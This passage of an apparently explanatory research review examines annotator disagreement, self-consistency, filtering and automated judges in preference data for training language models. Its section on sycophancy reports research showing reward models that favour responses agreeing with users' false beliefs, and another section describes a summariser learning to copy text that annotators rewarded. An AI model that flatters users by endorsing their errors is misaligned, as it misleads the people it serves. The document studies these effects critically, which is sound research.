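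Direct questions about values separate countries far more clearly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 500 people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart, to predict which of five countries each person came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The comparison between the two studies is inexact, because they have only India and Brazil in common and the statistical model could combine answers to dozens of questions. Still, the contrast fits an explanation that Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest for their own result. The survey's dimensions come from questions about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, which rarely come up in a request for travel tips. PLURAL cannot show whether this explanation is right, because AI models wrote its preferred and rejected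 responses from people's survey answers, and those people never compared the responses.

People's disagreements also depend on which responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models and found that, in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time. A grieving user who wants religious comfort cannot choose it if all four responses are secular. This may be one reason why style is the main cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because annotators who see responses with similar values are left to disagree about length and headings.

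To address this, the team had one model write several responses at once and instructed it to make them represent diverse values. This raised the two shares to 60% and 53%. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, a kind of evidence that the coders of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 lacked.

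### Several acceptable answers

Sometimes more than one response is right. Malaysia's independence can defensibly be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that training on a single preferred answer discards others that are valid from another cultural or historical point of view.

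To test how common such cases are, Chua and colleagues collected 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and public policy, with topics drawn from Malaysian online discussions. Three AI models each wrote one response to every prompt. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants, assigned at random, marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short written reason. They could accept any number of responses. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each won approval from two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the additional accepted responses a hidden consensus.

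But the 79% follows almost entirely from how often people said yes. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. Suppose that every judgement is independent and has this same chance p = 0.65 of being favourable, whatever the prompt, response or participant. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response is

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.72

and the chance that at least two of the three responses to a prompt reach such a majority is

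q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.80

Judgements with no cultural pattern would therefore give about 80%, compared with the 79% in the study. A stricter standard gives a similar result. All three participants accepted at least two of the responses on 23 prompts, and independent judgements would produce about 20. Participants may have had good reasons for every judgement, but the headline figure shows little beyond the fact that they accepted about two responses in three.

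Chua and colleagues checked whether some participants were accepting everything. They reasoned that, if so, people who accepted more responses would more often accept ones that lacked majority support. They found no such relationship (the correlation was −0.09). But independent judgements would not produce one either. Once a participant has accepted a response, it needs approval from only one of the other two to reach a majority, which happens 88% of the time (1 − 0.35²) regardless of how many responses that participant accepts.

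The written reasons are better evidence that culture matters, at least in some cases. All three participants accepted a response that gave practical advice about a proverb on village life, and two also accepted one that treated the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult. Two participants accepted a response about the use of Malay in a private company that explained the tension between national identity and business custom, though the favourite was more practical and they accepted that too. Other reasons have less to do with Malaysia. Participants approved of a response about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it weighed moral principle against career obligations and offered realistic options, which people in many countries might appreciate. The team presents these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often a cultural point of view changed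 which responses participants accepted.

People's willingness to accept several different responses matters for preference-based training even if culture doesn't explain it. Participants judged sets of three responses 321 times, and in 225 of those judgments they accepted more than one response. Across all possible pairs in the 321 judgments, participants accepted both responses in 41% of pairs and neither in 11%. An annotator who had to choose between two responses in such a pair would need a finer reason to prefer one, or would have to pick arbitrarily.

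## How consistent is one person's judgement?

People agree with their own earlier answers more often than with someone else's, but they still change their answers to a sizeable share of close comparisons. In two studies, participants repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. On the harder cases, they typically departed from their usual answer 10% to 20% of the time. The little evidence on AI responses suggests that annotators may be less consistent than these participants.

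### Asking the same person again

A second answer from the same person helps to separate error from lasting difference, because people who want different things match themselves more often than they match each other. Suppose that person i chooses response A with probability pᵢ each time, independently, and that these probabilities average P across people. Then

self-agreement = average of pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²

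agreement between people = P² + (1 − P)²

and self-agreement is higher by exactly twice the variance of pᵢ. The gap is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing A.

The best data on repeated judgements come from medical choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people to choose between fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. In one of them, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the other would gain 20 years and had no dependants. Answers split 53% to 47%, so two people would agree about half the time. On average, each person gave their more common answer 86% of the time. Allowing for the spread between participants, two answers from the same person matched roughly 80% of the time. This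 30-point gap means that most of the disagreement on this case came from differences between people. On easy comparisons, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time.

Misclicks explain little of the remaining inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2% of trials. Inattention doesn't fully explain it either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These participants still departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had some advantage over the other.

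The most direct test on AI responses is very small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 77%. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" ones to test their models. The 68% is lower than the 73% agreement between different people in some earlier studies. Under the formula above, average self-agreement cannot be lower than average agreement between people on the same set of comparisons, so these pairs were probably harder, or the low figure is partly due to chance. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and some changes may have been moves to or from it.

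People's general views about AI seem more consistent than their judgements of particular responses. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, and 92% agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still described them. But when they both rated and ranked conversations with four models in the same trial, the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreeing with one's own statement that a model should be honest and concise is easier than applying it to four conversations.

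People can be more consistent when the task is better defined. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the same news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80. By comparison, the 68% self-agreement on AI responses would be about 0.36 after correcting for chance, if people were choosing between two equally popular options.

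### Why people change their answers

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations do not record a preference at all. They draw on older survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. An annotator who has to rate "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may also have no preference but give a rating anyway.

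Other people do have relevant concerns but settle on an answer only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic described such preferences as constructed. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the information is the same. They may also choose one option but rate another higher, which could explain some of the mismatches in PRISM-X.

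Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people will defend a choice they did not make. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Wu concludes that annotators' preferences depend on how researchers elicit them. But participants could not see the two responses together on the explanation page, so many may have forgotten the wording or trusted the page. The experiment makes written explanations weaker evidence of why an annotator chose a response, but it does not show that participants would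 have chosen differently if asked again.

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each could give the same answers when asked again, so their different interpretations would look like a stable difference in preferences.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

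To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, whose participants rated responses to their own prompts. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). Neither dataset records choices between two responses, and the PluriHarms participants did not rate responses at all.

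Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They found these pairs using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

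Both figures include differences that people had good reason to make. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, people may have given different ratings because the responses differed. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs supports this. About 55% of pairs with identical prompts were inconsistent, compared with 51% of pairs with only loosely similar prompts, as calculated from the published counts. If the measure mainly captured people changing their minds about the same content, the rate should have been noticeably higher for the loosely similar prompts.

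In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the second asked for a more graphic account that included the cat's injuries. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the other. The team's later analysis counts those ratings as consistent.

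The team then narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The ratings differed by 35 points on average.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
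| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

The neutral answer about West could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another, so a change of focus could explain the change in rating. But the percentages in the table do not show how common each kind of judgement is, because the team selected these cases for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical responses received similar ratings. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, largely because the method asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

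Some of the 44 may not be judgements made at different times. According to Kirk and colleagues, after the opening prompt PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model together. If the two were identical, participants may have rated them differently for no particular reason. The greeting is a stronger example because its three ratings cannot all come from one such pair. At least one was given at a different time, and any two of them differ by at least 40 points.

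The test of wording used the three pairs of PluriHarms requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

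| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are about different facts, but almost everyone rated both as harmless, which leaves little room for disagreement. On the security prompts, many people changed their ratings a great deal, but the changes largely cancelled out and the average barely moved. The second reactor prompt had a lower average, which suggests that its wording mattered or that people saw a real difference in the request. Nobody rated exactly the same wording twice, so it is impossible to tell how many ratings would have moved by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same.

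### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Here they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

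A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which can happen even if the person is consistent. Suppose an annotator's ratings have an overall variance of 900, and the annotator rates five privacy prompts 20, 20, 50, 80 and 80. These five ratings also have a variance of 900, so the ratio is 1. The annotator may think some of the requests are harmless and others are not, and may give the same ratings again next week.

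Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and harm ratings was −0.65. The team interprets this to mean that inconsistent people are more permissive. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the correlation. If the same annotator rates five child-harm prompts 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, the variance is 17.5 and the ratio is only 0.02. Dividing by a person's overall variance corrects for someone who rates everything near 100, but not for themes in which nearly every rating is close to the limit.

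The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11. Together these are 28 prompts, or 18.7%. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, for which a modest shift in average ratings can change the majority. Removing the less consistent half may therefore have excluded people with a more permissive standard along with people who were unsure of theirs.

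### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

Critics could accept that ratings are noisy but deny that the field needs new categories, because statistical models can already give each annotator their own error rate and allow some items to be harder than others. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. This is the stronger of their two replies, because even a richer model needs repeated judgements to tell such answers apart. They also reply that the noise is not symmetric, because inconsistent annotators are more permissive. That reply is weak even if the link is real, since a model can give each annotator their own average level of strictness. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

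Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that errors average out by arguing that shared effects of wording or presentation do not. This is right in principle, although three pairs of prompts are too few to show how large those effects are. They also argue that inattention does not fully explain inconsistency, which persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content. The kidney studies support this. Ghafouri and colleagues expect human judgements to remain important for safety and evaluation even as other training methods spread. But they concede that it is not known how common the problem is, or whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

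To address concerns about cost, they give the example of a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, where repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. If someone matches their earlier answer on 16 of 20 items, their true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A test of this size can therefore catch people who are guessing but cannot reliably rank the others.

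### Instructions, labels and decisions

When annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, the instructions need to be clearer. Developers can define the word for the task, or ask separately about accuracy, warmth and practical use. Asking annotators how they understood the question is more informative here than asking them to answer it again.

Collecting more labels from the same person helps with random slips and weak preferences. If a person departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, which would produce 68% self-agreement, the majority of three independent answers matches that choice about 90% of the time. Answers from three different people would instead provide information about the population. For non-attitudes, more labels would only reveal an even split, which a "no preference" option could identify with fewer labels. If wording drives the answers, more labels with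 the same wording would repeat the bias, so developers need to vary the wording too.

Changes of mind are harder to handle. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Their later choices are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the choices alone. Asking people for their reasons could help, though Wu's experiment gives some reason to be cautious about the answers.

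When careful people understand a question the same way and keep giving opposite answers, someone has to decide whose view counts. Collecting more labels on the kidney comparison that split participants 53% to 47% would measure the division more precisely but would not settle which patient an allocation system should favour.

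## Does higher agreement mean a better training signal?

Higher agreement means a better training signal only up to a point. High agreement shows that a signal is reliable, because another annotator would probably have given the same answer, but it doesn't show that the signal is valid, meaning that annotators preferred the responses the developer or users want. Annotators can share a mistake or a shortcut, and a reward model then learns it more strongly than if they had disagreed.

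Developers still often treat agreement as a measure of quality. They screen annotators, write longer instructions and drop items that continue to divide people. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in finance, rewords or removes grading criteria with low agreement. These steps tend to raise agreement, but whether they improve the trained model depends on why people disagreed.

### Checklists

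The highest agreement comes from replacing one overall judgement with many small ones. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve visual material such as floor plans and medical scans. Three experts graded AI models' work on 50 of these tasks by marking each checklist item as pass or fail. Two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. In GDPval, where professionals chose the better of two deliverables, they agreed about 71% of the time.

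Singh and colleagues expected this result, because the items are factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance. The study covered only items with a weight of at least 3 out of 5, so it provides little evidence about minor ones.

But much of the judgement happened before the grading. For each task, one expert wrote a checklist, which had 71 items on average, and a second expert reviewed the task. A report's score is the weight of the items it passes divided by the total weight of all items. Suppose a checklist has three items with weights 5, 2 and 2. Report A passes only the first item and scores 5/9, or 56%, while report B passes the other two and scores 44%. If the first item had a weight of 3, A would score 43% and B 57%. The graders could agree on every item in both cases, but the change in weight would reverse which report scored higher.

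People who write their own checklists make different choices. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote checklists averaging 10.7 items, and two annotators' lists differed by 3.6 items on average. Two annotators' scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time, partly because annotators differed in when they gave partial credit.

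The choice of checklist items can also decide which response wins. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people used checklists to judge 100 pairs of responses. They picked the benchmark's preferred response 92% of the time with checklists written by people, but only 61% with checklists written by a Gemini model.

Checklists do not guarantee agreement, either. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews on dozens of detailed criteria, and alpha averaged only 0.198. This was partly because over 90% of grades were the same on some criteria, which lowers alpha. For proposals, agreement was lowest on content, such as motivation and methodology. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators disagreed where criteria were too vague. Members of the communities concerned had often relied on specific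 visual cues that the written criteria left out.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests asking annotators what is wrong with a summary, to reduce ambiguity without fixing the criteria in advance. Two annotators may name different problems but each accept that the other's is real.

Agreement can also fall when a task becomes more informative. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries, with an average kappa of 0.59. With a new interface, the same people ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, and kappa for their first choice fell to 0.46. Unfamiliarity with the interface probably explains part of the drop, since kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. A ranking contains more information than a single choice, so the lower kappa does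 not mean the new data were worse for training.

### Training on contested comparisons

Dropping contested comparisons removes errors, but it also removes the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of agreement using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix that reflected the range in the full dataset, and a random sample. Agreement ranged from an 11 to 11 split on one pair of summaries to a unanimous choice by all 22 annotators on another.

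The reward model trained on the mixed set learned fastest and was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

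| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the mixed set instead of the high-agreement set improved the match with experts on coherence and relevance but greatly weakened it on factual consistency. The four correlations average 0.57 for both sets. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that the mix of agreement levels affects which qualities a reward model learns. This is plausible, but they also note that the mixed and random sets had similar distributions of agreement. Those two sets still gave correlations of 0.35 and 0.69 for factual consistency, so much of the variation in the table may be chance.

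The accuracy test also favoured the mixed and random sets, because its comparisons were a random sample too. The test is still fair for a reward model that will have to score close pairs in use. When the team used the reward models to train a small summariser, the mixed set gave the highest scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. But ROUGE is a weak guide to quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it matched annotators' choices only about half the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

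The lowest-agreement set produced a poor result because picking one winner from an evenly split vote gives a random label. An 11–11 split is good evidence that two summaries deserve similar scores, but a model can learn this only if training uses all 22 votes.

Less extreme disagreement seems to do little harm. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that filtering its data generally made reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still worth including, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of engaging chat characters, found that reward models trained on conflicting labels, or on one randomly chosen label per pair, still predicted unanimous choices well. It adds that tasks requiring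 factual precision may need stricter standards.

Filtering has helped in other studies. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used consensus among evaluators to select 1,871 comparisons, which improved a 7-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks, though the paper does not claim that less data is always better. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's average reward by over 10%. But those users were simulated, and a single reward model defined what an attentive user would choose. Filtering should work best under these conditions, because any disagreement with the reward model is an error by definition.

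*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has better evidence that some recorded preferences are mistakes. Its developers used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With an older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%, so the method's success depends heavily on the filter.

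### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of removing annotators, a developer can give some of them more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which is A, B or a tie. Their method first guesses the true preferences from everyone's answers and estimates how often each annotator matches them. It then uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It drops comparisons whose inferred preference is a tie and gives the rest a consistency score:

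consistency = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of votes for A, leaving out ties and weighting each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability. Consistency is 1 if the votes are unanimous and 0 if they are evenly split. Comparisons with higher consistency get more weight in training.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models and three training methods. It improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, a relative of DPO that performed very poorly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting. With DPO and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MultiPref, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. On HelpSteer2 it raised the win rate from 35.0% to 36.7%, but the model had scored 36.9% before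 any of this training, so some of the reported gains only offset losses caused by training on the data.

Most of the benefit seems to come from inferring the preferences, which also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29% of comparisons. When the team removed this step but kept the weighting by consistency, the Arena-Hard result was 42.5%, lower than with ordinary DPO. HelpSteer2 does not identify annotators, so the method used each annotation's position in the record instead, and the resulting reliability estimates may not describe individual people.

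The method can also rate annotators as unreliable because they hold a minority preference. Suppose that four annotators always prefer the shorter response and a fifth always prefers the longer one. The fifth is as steady as the others, but the inferred preferences will follow the four. If the method gives those four a reliability of 0.9 and the fifth 0.1, the fifth has only 0.1/3.7, or 2.7%, of the weight. Consistency rises from 0.28 with equal weights to 0.82, so training treats a 4–1 split almost as a unanimous vote. Huang and colleagues reasonably describe the true preference as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct, but the calculation still gives less weight to anyone who regularly departs from it. The benchmarks do not show this effect because they do not measure how well the model serves the fifth annotator.

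### When annotators prefer copied text

The sentence-copying summariser in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is a well-known example of annotators rewarding the wrong thing. It won 96% of comparisons against human-written Reddit summaries, with each comparison decided by a majority vote of three annotators. If annotators were equally likely to choose the model's summary in every comparison, each chose it about 88% of the time, and two annotators agreed about 79% of the time. That agreement rate is higher than most published rates, even though the researchers thought the annotators were wrong.

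Copying did make summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked a sample, the copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. A version first trained on human-written summaries copied far less but was accurate on only 11 and 20. However, annotators also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, which accuracy alone does not explain. The suspected shortcut of checking for copied text could explain this preference, but the researchers did not observe it directly.

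For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI supervised its annotators more closely. It also collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and on video calls. Before annotators saw the original post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

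These annotators rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking. The earlier annotators' preference for copied text was therefore probably a mistake for Reddit posts but defensible for news, where the human-written summaries were weak. The researchers could not have detected this difference from the earlier annotators' agreement rate.

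Besides involving closer contact with annotators, the new study started its summariser from a model trained on human-written summaries. In the earlier study, that starting point alone had cut copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%. Closer contact also makes annotators agree with the researchers, which helps only if the researchers have the right standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* warns that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. It recommends that people affected by the technology help define good behaviour and work as annotators.

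### When annotators prefer agreement with the user

A shared preference can also teach a model to endorse false beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user is wrong, and they divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. They define annotators' bias as the average, over pairs with one response of each kind, of

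log(share who prefer the agreeing response / share who prefer the correction)

If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, this bias equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. When the difference is positive, even weak optimisation makes the trained model agree with false beliefs more often.

Higher agreement among annotators makes the training signal worse when they share a preference for flattery. If 60% of annotators prefer the more flattering response in every pair, the reward gap between the two responses is 0.41 and two annotators agree 52% of the time. If 90% prefer it, the gap is 2.20 and they agree 82% of the time. The second dataset trains the model to flatter users more strongly, even though it scores much better on agreement, the usual measure of quality.

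A majority that likes agreement is not always enough to create a positive gap. Suppose that a base model corrects the user half the time and otherwise gives one of ten agreeing responses, all equally likely. In nine cases 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response to the correction, but the tenth is so bad that only 1% do. The average bias is

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement with the user. Stronger optimisation mostly just eliminates the bad response and favours the other nine. At β = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises from 50% to about 57%. Shapira and colleagues note that strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the effect in this way.

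To see how common positive gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the gap was positive, meaning the endorsing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less likely on the others.

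These experiments show that a reward gap predicts behaviour, but not that annotators' liking for agreement caused the gap. A reward model might also favour a false answer because it fails to recognise the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias may be stronger when people judge responses to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. People judged responses to their own prompts in both PRISM and Anthropic's early data.

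Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example with ten agreeing responses, a penalty of 0.30 would keep the share of agreeing responses at 50% when β = 1. But applying the correction requires knowing which users are wrong. Annotators' choices do not contain that information, however closely the annotators agree, so the developer has to check the facts separately.

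## Can an automated judge settle the disagreement?

An automated judge is an AI model that compares or grades responses in place of a person, and it can give a clear verdict on every comparison. If people disagree because somebody misread a response or missed an error, a careful judge could be right more often than the annotators. If they disagree because they want different things, choosing one response favors some people's preferences over others', and the training data no longer shows the disagreement even though it remains unresolved.

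Developers use automated judges mainly because people are slow. The professionals in GDPval took more than an hour per comparison on average, and training needs scores for far more responses than people could read, which is why the standard method trains a reward model. A general-purpose language model with written instructions can replace even the annotators whose choices the reward model would have learned from. It can also rank finished models, and a developer can change its standard by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions. The usual evidence for such a judge is its rate of agreement with people, but that rate can mean several things when people disagree with each other.

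### Agreement with whom?

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and everyone would give the same answer again. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A judge's score depends on whose answer it has to match:

| Judge | Agrees with a random person | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 60% | 100% |
| Picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 60% |
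| Always picks B | 40% | 0% |

If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 52% of the time. The judge only uses which response is more popular, and no judge can do better on this pair without information about the person it has to match.

If a share p of people prefer the popular response, the judge's advantage over a human annotator is

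p − (p² + (1 − p)²) = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

A judge that always picks the majority answer can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. The gap is largest when people split 75/25, where the judge agrees with a person 75% of the time and two people agree 62.5% of the time. At an 84/16 split, the figures are 84% and 73%. Human–human agreement is therefore not a ceiling, and a judge can exceed it without detecting anything that people missed.

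The judge that picks A 60% of the time reproduces the population's views exactly, but it scores lower on both measures than the judge that always picks A. To reward a judge for predicting the whole spread of views, a developer can ask it for a probability and score that against individual people's answers, using the same loss that trains reward models. A judge that gives A a 60% chance has an average loss of 0.67. One that gives A a 95% chance would match the majority label every time, but its average loss is 1.23, worse than the 0.69 of a judge that always gives 50%.

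### Clear winners on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues gave an automated judge the response pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard and counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| How annotators judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
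| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often when people had strong and opposite preferences as when they agreed, so it failed to detect conflict. It named a winner less often on pairs that most people called a tie, so it could to some extent recognise two responses of similar quality.

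Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would declare a tie when annotators' preferences diverge over a pair of responses. This seems too strict for some pairs. With four annotators, a 3–1 vote can count as diverging, and a judge that names the more popular response reports that vote fairly. In a 2–2 vote, neither response is more popular, but the judge's verdict looks the same in both cases.

The judge also consistently favoured certain ways of handling contested requests. On divided pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts where one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both responses refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that did not. A response that plainly stated it could not comply won only 22% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave responses that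 covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

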